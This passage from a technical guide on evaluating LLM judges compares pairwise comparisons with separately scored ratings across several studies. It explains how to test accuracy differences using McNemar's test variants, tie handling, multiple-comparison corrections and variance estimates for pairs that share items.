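| Elo | 5 | 0.410 | 0.267 | 0.225 |

With the same number of calls, the separate scores had the higher rank correlation and, after recalibration, the higher kappa. Averaging improved the ranking but barely changed kappa at the threshold of 6, because averaging five inflated scores doesn't remove the inflation.

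Kappa at the matched threshold rose and fell as the number of calls increased, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. With so few papers, the gap between 0.482 and 0.410 may also be partly due to chance.

On the large set, Elo used 12.5 calls per paper and separate scoring used three. Huang and Zhou did not run separate scoring with 12.5 calls, but we can roughly estimate the result. The average of three scores had a correlation of 0.204 with reviewers, and single scores from different runs had an agreement of 0.417. If the runs differ only through independent noise, averaging 12 or 13 of them would raise the correlation with reviewers to about 0.23, compared with 0.142 for Elo.

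Elo could probably have done better as well. Huang and Zhou updated the ratings in a single pass, in the order the answers came back, and acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry fit would have been a stronger method. Their rankings from 15 and from 25 comparisons per paper correlated at only 0.811, although the 25 included the original 15. Much of a paper's Elo rating therefore depended on which opponents it happened to meet. The separate scores thus outperformed a fairly basic use of comparisons, with a small model from 2024.

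### One proposal at a time on TASTE

Tests on newer models are scarcer, but Baig and colleagues ran one as part of TASTE. They showed Claude Fable 5 one safety proposal at a time instead of two, along with the question the proposal answered, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 with two decimal places. They then treated the higher-scoring proposal in each pair as the model's preference and checked these preferences against the reference answers.

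Fable 5 was right on 58% of the pairs when it scored the two items separately and on 60% when it compared them directly. At the lowest reasoning effort, the figures were 46% and 48%. Each two-point difference amounts to about two of the 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty of each model's accuracy at roughly ten points in either direction. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either format for this model.

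The comparisons again used more model calls. Each pair took four, because the model saw it in both orders, with and without the research question. Separate scoring needs at most two calls per pair, and fewer when a score is reused across pairs. However, the reference answers also came from scores that researchers had given to individual proposals, which may have favored separate scoring.

### Why the studies disagree

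| | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and Zhou | Baig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Fable 5 |
| Text | Main text of the paper | Title and abstract | Short proposal |
| Separate scores | One whole-paper rating after three reviews | Average of up to five scores | One score with two decimals |
| Comparisons per paper | About 840 | 10 or 25 | Only the pairs in the benchmark |
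| Reference answer | Citations | Mean reviewer score | One researcher's scores |
| Result | Comparisons far ahead | Separate scores slightly ahead after recalibration | No clear difference |

Ties are a likely reason ratings did poorly in the first study. Suppose a conference has 100 papers and 30 places, and an evaluator rates ten papers 8, fifty papers 7 and the rest lower. The ten best-rated papers get in, and the other twenty places go to papers drawn at random from the fifty with a 7, even if the evaluator had a fairly good idea of which of those were better. A fixed threshold of 7 wouldn't help, because it would admit sixty papers. Separate scores did much better in the two studies that allowed finer distinctions, through averaging or decimal places.

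The number of calls also differs a hundredfold, so the advantage of comparisons can't be credited to the format alone. Zhang and colleagues found that their rankings correlated with reviewers' scores at 0.24 for ICLR 2024 and 0.27 for ICLR 2023. Both correlations are above the 0.142 that Huang and Zhou got from Elo on a full year of submissions, and close to the 0.23 estimated above for repeated scores. Zhang and colleagues may have done better than Huang and Zhou because they used hundreds of comparisons and the main text of each paper, although the two studies also covered different years.

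The first two studies both used GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model cannot explain why they disagree, but it can easily change the result elsewhere. When Huang and Zhou repeated their small test with Llama 3.3-70B, neither separate scores nor Elo had any real correlation with the reviewers. With GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation was 0.194 for separate scores and 0.035 for Elo.

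*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* compares the pairwise method of Zhang and colleagues with an AI reviewer that scores one paper at a time, using models from three companies. Its results, on another set of ICLR 2025 papers, are similarly mixed.

| Model's developer | Rank correlation, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Decision accuracy, scores | Decision accuracy, comparisons |
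|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.311 | 0.264 | 69.7% | 64.4% |
| Google | 0.166 | 0.235 | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Zhipu | 0.303 | 0.302 | 38.0% | 62.5% |

One model ranked the papers better with comparisons, another ranked them better with labels, and the third, the Zhipu model, ranked them equally well with both. The threshold problem appeared again with this third model, because its decisions based on comparisons, which accepted a fixed share of the papers, were far more accurate than those based on labels. Training on comparisons improved the pairwise method considerably. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.409, about the same as the 0.401 of a model twice its size trained to review and score single papers.

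Using citations as the reference answer may have favoured comparisons in the earlier citation study. Huang and Zhou found citation counts for 126 of their papers, and on these Elo correlated better with citations than separate scores did (0.308 against 0.238). This matches the direction of the earlier result, though the sample is small. Elo also agreed better with the reviewers on these papers (0.353 against 0.293), so the subset itself may explain part of the difference. Reviewers' own scores predicted citations much better than either method, with a correlation of 0.568.

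A third format, in which the model saw five papers together and scored each one, correlated more strongly with citations (0.380) than either Elo or single scores did. Most of this correlation remained after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores, whereas the other two shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Reading papers side by side may therefore help even when the evaluator answers with scores. This format has an order effect too, since papers listed earlier in the prompt tended to get higher scores.

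Coarse ratings and unequal budgets seem the most likely explanation for most of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found, but nobody has tested this directly. A test would require averaging a few hundred ratings per paper on the same 7,158 submissions and comparing the averages with the existing ranking.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The laboratory with 120 past proposals in four tiers could compare the formats for its own evaluator as follows.

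1. Use the same proposals and the same text. An evaluator that reads full proposals in one format and summaries in the other is taking two different tests. The mix of proposals should resemble the ones it will judge in practice, especially if the laboratory wants to know how accurate its decisions will be.

2. Use the same model, reasoning effort and criterion. If the prompt for labels explains what counts as novel, the prompt for comparisons should explain it too.

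3. Give both formats the same number of calls. With 600 calls, the evaluator can label or score each proposal five times, or compare 300 pairs in both orders. The comparisons will still read twice as much text. If the laboratory pays mainly for text, it should also run a version with 150 pairs.

4. Combine the answers well. Repeated scores should be averaged without rounding, and repeated labels can be averaged after numbering the classes from 1 to 4. For a ranking from comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit is better than a single pass of Elo because the sequence of the comparisons cannot affect it.

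5. Turn the labels or scores into implied preferences and check them on the same pairs as the direct choices. A tie gets half credit. Suppose labels put 45 of 100 pairs in the right order, reverse 15 and tie on 40, while direct comparison is right on 68. With half credit, the labels score 65%. Leaving out the ties would raise this to 75% and make labels look better than comparisons, and counting ties as errors would lower it to 45%. The same rule should apply to people. The human estimate of 77% on TASTE leaves out seven tied pairs, and half credit for those would bring it down to about 75%.

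6. Set the thresholds on separate data. Huang and Zhou used the true rejection rate of the papers they were testing, which is fine for finding out why two methods differ but is unavailable for new papers. The laboratory can divide its proposals into three groups of 40, choose each format's threshold on two groups, test it on the third, and repeat until every group has been tested. For comparisons, it should fit all 120 proposals together, because strengths from separate fits have different zero points. The reference answers of the group under test must stay hidden while it chooses the threshold.

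7. Report the order and the decisions separately. The share of pairs in the right order, with half credit for ties, shows how well each format ranks proposals. Kappa shows how well it decides, and the laboratory should give it both for the original threshold and for the recalibrated one. If a format does badly only at the original threshold, changing that number is much cheaper than switching to another format.

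## Testing a difference with the exact McNemar test

If one evaluator gets 84% of its comparisons right and another gets 76%, the first may be better, or the gap may be due to chance in which pairs were tested. When both evaluators answered the same comparisons, the McNemar test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. It uses only the discordant comparisons, those that one evaluator got right and the other got wrong.

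### The two-by-two table

Every comparison belongs in one of four cells.

| | Evaluator 2 right | Evaluator 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 right | a | b |
| Evaluator 1 wrong | c | d |

With N comparisons in total, the first evaluator's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the second's is (a + c)/N. The difference is

(b − c)/N

Comparisons that both evaluators get right or both get wrong affect the two accuracies equally, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from b and c.

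The ordinary test for two percentages assumes that each evaluator judged a separate random sample of pairs. When both judge the same pairs, easy pairs usually raise both scores and hard pairs lower both, so the gap between the scores varies less than the ordinary test assumes. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing AI models in medicine, makes the same distinction between McNemar's test and a simple chi-square test, and lists comparing two classifiers on one dataset as one use of McNemar's test.

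### The exact p-value

If the two evaluators are equally accurate, each discordant comparison is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With n = b + c discordant comparisons, the probability that exactly k of them favour the first evaluator is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n comparisons.

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. If m is the smaller of b and c, it equals

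p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

When b and c are equal, the formula gives more than 1 because it counts the middle outcome twice, so the p-value is set to 1. This calculation is also called the sign test. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* notes that the McNemar test and the sign test are the same when each response has only two possible values.

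*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses a study of 21 children whose airways were tested before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had overreactive airways only before the transplant, and seven had them only after it. The test ignores the other 13 children because their results did not change. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as one to seven would be 2 × (1 + 8)/256, so the p-value is 0.070.

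At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test needs at least six discordant comparisons to find a significant difference, and more if they don't all favour the same evaluator. A split of 5 to 0 gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, and a split of 6 to 0 gives 2/64, or 0.031.

| Comparisons favouring the weaker evaluator | Needed for the stronger one | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
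| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.035 |

This is enough to show that one difference reported in TASTE is not statistically significant, even without knowing b and c. Claude Fable 5's direct choices were right on about two more of the 92 pairs than the preferences implied by its separate scores. The p-value would be lowest if the two formats had disagreed on only two pairs, both in favour of direct choice, and it would still be 0.5.

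### Mid-p and chi-square versions

The test is older than cheap computing. In *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947), Quinn McNemar of Stanford University presented two formulas for judging such differences and pointed out that one had a chi-square equivalent. The modern chi-square version calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and looks up the p-value in the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For the airway study, this gives 36/8, or 4.5, and a p-value of 0.034. A later variant with a "continuity correction" subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, which brings the result closer to the exact test. The statistic falls to 25/8 and the p-value rises to 0.077.

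The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which means subtracting C(n, m)/2ⁿ from the two-sided exact p-value. For the airway study, this gives 0.070 − 8/256 = 0.039. If b and c are equal, the mid-p value is instead 1 minus half the probability of that split.

The difference in these eight discordant cases is therefore significant at the 5% level under two versions of the test but not under the other two. To judge which versions are more reliable, Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each would give a significant result at that level when no difference existed, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 matched pairs.

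| Version | Airway study | Average false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Chi-square | 0.034 | 4.3% | 5.37% |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.077 | 1.9% | 3.57% |

The exact test is stricter than its 5% threshold requires, which makes real differences harder to detect. In scenarios where the two success rates differed by 25 percentage points, it needed an average of 49 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. The mid-p version needed 43 and the uncorrected chi-square 42. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version in general, and the uncorrected chi-square for anyone who accepts a false positive rate that can slightly exceed 5%. They advise against the exact test and the corrected chi-square in all situations.

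That advice is a little too strong. With exactly eight discordant comparisons, the mid-p version treats a 7 to 1 split as significant, although coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 7.0% of the time. Its false alarm rate stays below 5% in the study because the rate is averaged over tests with different numbers of discordant comparisons. The exact test keeps the rate at or below 5% for every number of discordant comparisons, which matters to a laboratory that will replace a working evaluator based on one result. For most other purposes, the mid-p version is the better choice. Whoever runs the test should pick a version before seeing the answers and publish b and c, so that readers can calculate the other versions.

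The appendix of *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* sensibly uses chi-square for 20 or more discordant examples and mid-p for fewer, but its printed mid-p formula is wrong. It subtracts only half of C(n, m)/2ⁿ from the doubled tail instead of all of it. For the airway study, the printed formula would give 0.055 instead of 0.039.

### A fine-tuned ensemble against the expert majority

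Gong and colleagues compared their best pair of fine-tuned models with the majority vote of the human experts on 89 management pitches. The task was to choose the correct tier from four for each pitch, so the units are pitches rather than comparisons, but the table works the same way.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble right | 24 | 32 |
| Ensemble wrong | 13 | 20 |

The ensemble was right on 56 pitches (62.9%) and the experts on 37 (41.6%). Of the 45 discordant pitches, 32 favoured the ensemble.

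Gong and colleagues describe exact McNemar tests in their methods section, but for this table they report the corrected chi-square, (19 − 1)²/45 = 7.20, with a p-value of 0.0073. Recalculating from the same counts gives p-values of 0.0066 for the exact test and 0.0045 for mid-p. With 45 discordant pitches, the choice of version doesn't change the conclusion that the ensemble was better at naming the tier.

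An unpaired test would have given nearly the same p-value here (0.0044). If the ensemble's successes had been unrelated to the experts', both would have been right on about 23 pitches, and the actual number was 24. The two succeeded on largely different pitches, so a paired test had little shared difficulty to remove.

The table also doesn't show how large each error was. A pitch that the ensemble missed by one tier and the experts missed by three would count among the 20 that both got wrong.

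### A fine-tuned model against its original

On the 300 comparisons, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 253 times and the original 228 times. Gong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0006 but not the discordant counts. If they used the exact test, b must be 38 and c must be 13, the only counts that differ by 25 (253 − 228) and give that p-value. Counts of 37 and 12 would give 0.0005, and counts of 39 and 14 would give 0.0008. An earlier version of the paper says the test was exact and reports the p-value as 0.000621, which is what 38 and 13 give.

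| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned right | 215 | 38 |
| Fine-tuned wrong | 13 | 34 |

An unpaired test of 253 against 228 gives a p-value of about 0.01, about 17 times larger than the McNemar test gives. The unpaired test ignores that the two models share most of their successes and failures. If their errors were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 96 comparisons, but they disagreed on only 51. A lead of 25 is much less likely to arise by chance in 51 coin tosses than in 96.

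The p-value of 0.0006 assumes independent comparisons, but the 300 pairs reuse the same 120 pitches, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value suggests.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't tell a laboratory whether the better evaluator is worth its price. For that, it needs the size of the difference and a margin of error. A simple 95% interval is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

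| | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against experts | 21.3 points | 7.3 to 35.4 |
| Fine-tuned against original | 8.3 points | 3.8 to 12.9 |

The ensemble's lead over the experts could be modest or very large. The fine-tuned model's lead is smaller but estimated much more precisely, because that comparison used more items and the two models disagreed on a smaller share of them (17%, compared with 51% for the ensemble and the experts).

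The interval is also the best guard against reading a large p-value as proof of equality. Suppose Fable 5's two formats had disagreed on 22 of the 92 TASTE pairs, 12 in favour of direct choice and 10 in favour of separate scores. The exact p-value would be 0.83, but the interval would run from about 8 points in favour of separate scores to 12 points in favour of direct choice, so the test could easily miss a difference that matters.

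The simple formula fails when there are few disagreements. If two evaluators judged 50 comparisons and got the same ones right and the same ones wrong, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as though they had been proved equal. A common correction adds 1 to both b and c and 2 to N, which in this example gives a margin of 5.3 points either way.

The interval can also contradict the exact test. For the airway study, the simple formula gives an interval of 5 to 52 points, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.070. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* covers intervals compatible with the exact test. The R package ratesci, documented in *Paired contrasts*, calculates several kinds of interval for paired data.

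### What the test can compare

The test needs two answers to every item, each marked right or wrong against the same reference answer. The answers can come from two models, one model with two prompts, or one model before and after training. They can also come from one model in two formats, if its labels or scores imply preferences for the same pairs it compared directly.

The exact McNemar test cannot compare accuracy on four labels with accuracy on pairwise comparisons. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 named the right tier for 55.0% of the 120 pitches and chose the right pitch in 84.3% of the 300 pairs. These results cannot form the two-by-two table that the test needs, because no item has an answer in both formats. Adjusting for guessing gives 40% and 69% but does not create matched answers. The valid test would convert the model's 120 labels into implied preferences for the 300 pairs and compare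 those with its direct choices.

An average over several models does not fit the test either, because it does not give an answer for each pitch. The eleven frontier models that Gong and colleagues tested averaged 31.1% on the labels. In the earlier version of the paper, they treated 31.05% as a known constant and tested the ensemble against it with a binomial test. In the later version, they instead took the most common label among the eleven models for each pitch. This vote was right on 38.6% of the 114 pitches where it produced a winner, and it can be paired with the ensemble's answers.

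Treating a measured accuracy as exact also makes a result look more certain than it is. Gong and colleagues did this when they tested each fine-tuned model separately against the experts' 41.6%. That figure comes from 89 pitches, so it has its own margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The McNemar test also needs one answer per item when a model is run repeatedly. Gong and colleagues ran each frontier model eight times on every pitch, so a model could be right on a pitch three times out of eight. For the test, they used a single answer per pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right on 43.3% of the pitches, compared with an average of 38.8% over the eight runs. The test therefore compared the ensemble with an unusually good run of Gemini, and the ensemble was still more accurate (corrected chi-square, p = 0.0092).

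A paired t-test can use the fractions directly because it works with the difference between two scores on each item. On 1,520 pitches from eight fields, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning averaged 31.2% correct over eight runs, compared with 32.3% without reasoning, and the paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.047. When Gong and colleagues reduced the eight runs to a majority vote and used McNemar's test, the p-value was 0.012. The t-test result describes a typical run and the McNemar result describes a majority vote, so a laboratory should choose the test that matches how it will use the model.

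When each pair is shown in both orders, counting the two orders as separate observations can also make the p-value too small. Suppose 12 discordant comparisons favour one evaluator and 5 favour the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.14. If the answers are the same in both orders, counting each order separately doubles the counts to 24 and 10 and lowers the p-value to 0.024, even though the evaluators have not judged any new pairs.

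### Ties in the test

Comparisons that both evaluators get right or both get wrong need no special treatment. It is harder to handle an evaluator's answer that is a tie, for example because it gave both items the same label. The test counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a tie can't receive half credit.

In the previous section's example, the labels tied on 40 of 100 pairs. Suppose they overlap with the direct choices as follows.

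| Order implied by the labels | Direct choice right | Direct choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38 | 7 |
| Reversed | 6 | 9 |
| Tied | 24 | 16 |

The same answers can provide no evidence of a difference or very strong evidence, depending on how the experimenter treats ties. If the experimenter leaves ties out, 60 pairs remain. Only direct choice is right on 6 of them and only the labels are right on 7, which gives a p-value of 1. If ties count as errors for the labels, the 24 tied pairs that direct choice got right are added to its 6. The split is then 30 to 7, and the p-value is 0.0002.

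With half credit for ties, the labels score 65% and direct choice 68%. To test this gap, the experimenter subtracts one format's score from the other's on each pair, which gives 1, ½, 0, −½ or −1. If the formats were equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. A computer can flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. This happens 60% of the time in this example, so the p-value is 0.60. When there are no ties, the procedure reproduces the exact McNemar test, so it is a natural extension of that test to data with ties.

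Breaking ties with a coin toss also gives each tie half credit on average. But the p-value then depends on how the tosses land, so a second experimenter with the same data could get a different p-value.

Ties in a vote cause a similar problem. The experts' votes were tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, and Gong and colleagues excluded these, leaving 89 in their table. Subtracting the published totals shows that the ensemble was right on 17 of the excluded pitches, or 55%, compared with 63% of the rest. Its accuracy on the 89 pitches therefore slightly overstates its accuracy on all 120, and the test covers only pitches on which the experts reached a decision.

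### Several contrasts

Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. The nineteen models on TASTE form 171 pairs, so even if all of them were equally good, a test with an actual false alarm rate of 5% would produce eight or nine "significant" differences on average.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Gong and colleagues applied it to four tests comparing their ensemble with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the vote of the eleven models, the experts and a panel of junior researchers. The largest p-value was 0.0092, or 0.037 after correction, so all four differences remained significant.

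Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of contrasts, the next by that number minus one, and so on. It treats the first contrast with a result above 0.05, and all later ones, as not significant. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

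The earlier version of the paper reports three exact tests of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 300 comparisons, without correction. The discordant counts below are reconstructed from the p-values and totals, as before.

| Compared with | Only fine-tuned right | Only the other right | Exact p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original | 38 | 13 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 17 | 0.0065 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
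| GPT-5.2 High | 36 | 19 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.030 |

The lead over GPT-5.2 High narrowly remains significant with the Holm correction but not with Bonferroni. Neither correction accounts for the shared pitches, which could matter for a p-value this close to the threshold.

The number of contrasts must include every test the experimenter ran or would have reported if the result had been favorable. A fourth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was right on 74.0% of the same comparisons, and its contrast with the fine-tuned model belongs in this family. The gap between the two models is so wide that including this contrast would leave all three conclusions under Holm unchanged.

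A single test is enough if you only need to know whether any of several evaluators differ. Cochran's Q extends the McNemar chi-square to three or more evaluators on the same items. Gong and colleagues used it on the labels of the eleven frontier models and got a p-value of 0.573, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

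## Pairs that share items, and how many pairs are needed

The McNemar test assumes that comparisons are independent, but most pairwise benchmarks use the same items several times. On average, each of the 120 management pitches appears in five of the 300 comparisons. Four of TASTE's 50 proposals each appear in ten of its 92 pairs. Two comparisons that share an item can be wrong for the same reason, so the results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

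### One misread proposal, several errors

An evaluator that misunderstands an excellent proposal may prefer every weaker proposal to it, and the test then counts that one mistake as an error in each pair. Political scientists have the same problem when they study relations between pairs of countries. As Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) explain in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, a new leader in one country can change its relations with all the others, and an ordinary analysis would treat each change as a separate event.

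An evaluator's judgments of a few frequently used items can raise its score from below 50% to above it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 56% on TASTE, but Baig and colleagues found that it scored only 40% on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals. It must therefore have been right on about 31 of the other 40 pairs, or 77%.

When pairs share an item, the effects of misjudging it can partly cancel. An evaluator that overrates a middling proposal will wrongly prefer it to better ones but rightly prefer it to worse ones. TASTE's two-point gap reduces this cancelling. On a scale from 1 to 5, a proposal scored 4 or 5 can only be the better one in a pair and a proposal scored 1 or 2 can only be the worse one, so only a proposal scored 3 can be either.

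Gong and colleagues justify their McNemar tests by noting that both evaluators judged the same items. That is a good reason to pair the evaluators' answers, but it doesn't make the comparisons independent of each other.

### How much the uncertainty grows

For each comparison, let the result difference be 1 if only the first evaluator is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. If each comparison shares an item with k others, and the result differences of two such comparisons have a correlation of r, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of

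1 + kr

When every pitch appears five times, each of the two pitches in a pair also appears in four other pairs, so k is 8. The table applies this to two of the contrasts from the management study, using assumed correlations. Without shared pitches, z is (b − c)/√(b + c), the square root of the chi-square statistic.

| Assumed correlation | Variance factor | Fine-tuned against original GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 against GPT-5.2 High |
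|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | z = 3.50, p = 0.0005 | z = 2.29, p = 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | z = 2.96, p = 0.003 | z = 1.94, p = 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | z = 2.61, p = 0.009 | z = 1.71, p = 0.087 |

The improvement from fine-tuning remains significant under both assumptions. With a correlation of 0.05, its 95% interval widens from 3.8–12.9 points to 2.9–13.7. The lead over GPT-5.2 High is no longer significant, even with the smaller correlation. A random draw also uses some pitches more than others, which raises the average k to about 10 and the factors to 1.5 and 2.

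The effect of a correlation as small as 0.05 depends on how many comparisons share it. Kotawala (2026) measured this in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, using MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For two models with neighbouring ranks, the differences between their results had a correlation of 0.036 within a subject. Because each subject had about 859 questions, that correlation meant that telling the models apart required 13,621 questions instead of 432.

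### Disjoint pairs

The simplest remedy is to use each item only once. The McNemar test then needs no correction, but 120 pitches give only 60 pairs. If pairs share items, the number of comparisons divided by the variance factor gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

| Comparisons from 120 pitches | Uses of each pitch | Equivalent independent pairs, r = 0.05 | Equivalent independent pairs, r = 0.10 |
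|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 300 | 5 | 214 | 167 |
| 600 | 10 | 316 | 214 |
| 5,400 (all pairs from different tiers) | 90 | 545 | 287 |

Disjoint pairs are therefore wasteful when items are scarce. The correlation between comparisons that share an item would have to reach 0.5 before 300 comparisons gave no more information than 60 disjoint pairs. But reusing items brings diminishing returns, and a laboratory that can get more proposals will learn more from those than from further pairs of the old ones.

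### Resampling items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data and checking how much the result changes. The usual version would draw from the 300 comparisons, ignoring that some of them share items. *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023) recommends drawing items instead. The steps for the management pitches are as follows.

1. Draw 120 pitches at random from the 120, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up several times and others not at all.
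2. Count each comparison as many times as its two pitches came up, multiplied together. If A came up twice, B three times and C never, the comparison of A with B counts six times and the comparison of A with C drops out.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the two evaluators from these counts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

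All comparisons with a misread pitch now enter or leave the sample together, so the estimate includes the errors they share.

Resampling items exaggerates the uncertainty when each item appears only a few times. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) analyses a version for tables with separate rows and columns, and finds that it overestimates the variance by twice the variance from ordinary resampling. The same arithmetic applies to pairs of proposals. If the true variance factor is 1.4, resampling comparisons gives about 1 and resampling items gives about 3.4. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 against the original, z would then be 1.90 instead of 2.96, and a real improvement would look as if it might be chance. Subtracting twice the ordinary variance from the item-based variance, as the paper suggests, brings the factor back to 1.4. With all 5,400 pairs, the correction would matter much less, because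 resampling items would give a factor of 11.9 against a true 9.9.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) studies tests in which a system decides whether two images match, and the same image appears in many pairs. It favours two item-based methods. The vertex bootstrap replaces any comparison of an image with itself by a randomly chosen real comparison, and the double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly drops each image or counts it double. Both give the right variance in large samples, unlike two other methods the paper considers. *Network Data* (2019) describes a procedure that adapts to cases where sharing an item creates no correlation, although a simplified version of the procedure is still too cautious in such cases. According to *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays* (2020), Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no method of resampling the raw data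 always gives the right variance for the average of a table with random rows and columns.

### Calculating the variance directly

Aronow and colleagues avoid resampling altogether. Their estimate of the variance starts with the usual sum of squared errors and adds the product of the errors for every two comparisons that share an item. If two evaluators are assumed to be equally good and no pair appears twice, this reduces to a simple formula. For each item, let T be the number of its comparisons that only the first evaluator got right, minus the number that only the second got right. The variance of b − c is then

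(sum of T² over all items) − (b + c)

If no item appears in more than one discordant comparison, the sum is 2(b + c) and the formula gives b + c, as in the ordinary chi-square version of the McNemar test.

Suppose 10 discordant comparisons favour the first evaluator and 2 favour the second. The ordinary test gives z = 8/√12 = 2.31 and a p-value of 0.021. Now suppose 4 of those 10 involve the same proposal, which the second evaluator misread. That proposal has a T of 4 and contributes 16 to the sum. The other 20 places in the 12 comparisons belong to proposals that each appear once and contribute 1. The variance is 36 − 12 = 24, twice the 12 used in the ordinary test, so z falls to 1.63 and the p-value rises to 0.10.

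The estimate needs a fair number of items. In simulations with 20 to 150 items and every possible pair, Aronow and colleagues found that their standard errors became reliable at about 50 to 100 items, while methods that ignored the shared items gave standard errors that were far too small. The management study has enough, with 120 pitches. TASTE has 50 proposals, but four of them appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so the estimate is less reliable there. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (Tabord-Meehan, 2015) examines when a test based on a very similar estimate can be trusted and offers a correction for small samples.

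### Clustered McNemar tests

Medical researchers have versions of the McNemar test for data that come in separate groups. McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, compares two kinds of scan on 51 glands from 21 patients. On 8 glands, only one of the two scans was right, and in 7 of those cases it was the same kind of scan. The ordinary chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.034, but it assumes that the glands are independent, and glands from the same patient are not.

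Valerie Durkalski's method first calculates a result for each patient. If b and c are the discordant counts for a patient with n glands, the result is (b − c)/n. The test statistic is

χ² = (sum of the results)² / (sum of the squared results)

Six patients have nonzero results: −2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 1/2, −1 and −1/3. Their sum is −2.17 and the sum of their squares is 2.03, so χ² is 2.32 and the p-value is 0.128. Nancy Obuchowski's method, which weights patients by their number of glands, gives a p-value of 0.090. The difference between the scans is not significant with either method.

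Both methods fail when shared items link all the comparisons into one group. If A is compared with B, B with C, and C with D, the three comparisons belong to the same group even though A and D are never compared. With 300 random comparisons of 120 pitches, such chains connect nearly every pitch. When there is only one group, Durkalski's formula divides the square of that group's result by itself, so the statistic is always 1 and the p-value is 0.32, whatever the evaluators answered. Obuchowski's formula divides by the number of groups minus one, which is zero. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups also fails, because it can only draw the same group again.

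A laboratory can avoid this when it chooses the pairs. It could divide its 120 proposals into 30 groups of four, each with one proposal from every tier, and compare all six pairs within each group. That gives 180 comparisons in 30 separate groups, and both methods work. It also keeps the same mix of distances as in a random draw.

Grouping by two things at once is another option when the items in a pair come from different sets, such as new proposals compared with a fixed list of old ones. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) grouped a language model's survey answers both by question and by the biography of the person it was playing. The large effects remained significant, but several small ones did not. For ordinary pairs of proposals, grouping by the better item and by the worse item is not enough, because it misses the link between two pairs when the same proposal is the better item in one and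 the worse item in the other.

### Answers that are not new pairs

False replication means counting several answers about one pair as if they came from several pairs. On TASTE, each model gives four answers for each of 92 pairs, 368 in all, and Baig and colleagues correctly average them into one verdict per pair. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 responses to each short scenario from its language models and grouped them by scenario when calculating standard errors. The Python library *evalci* (2026) likewise resamples all the answers to a question together.

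Repetition does help, but only with part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. With N independent pairs and m answers to each, the variance of the average is

(data variance + prediction variance / m) / N

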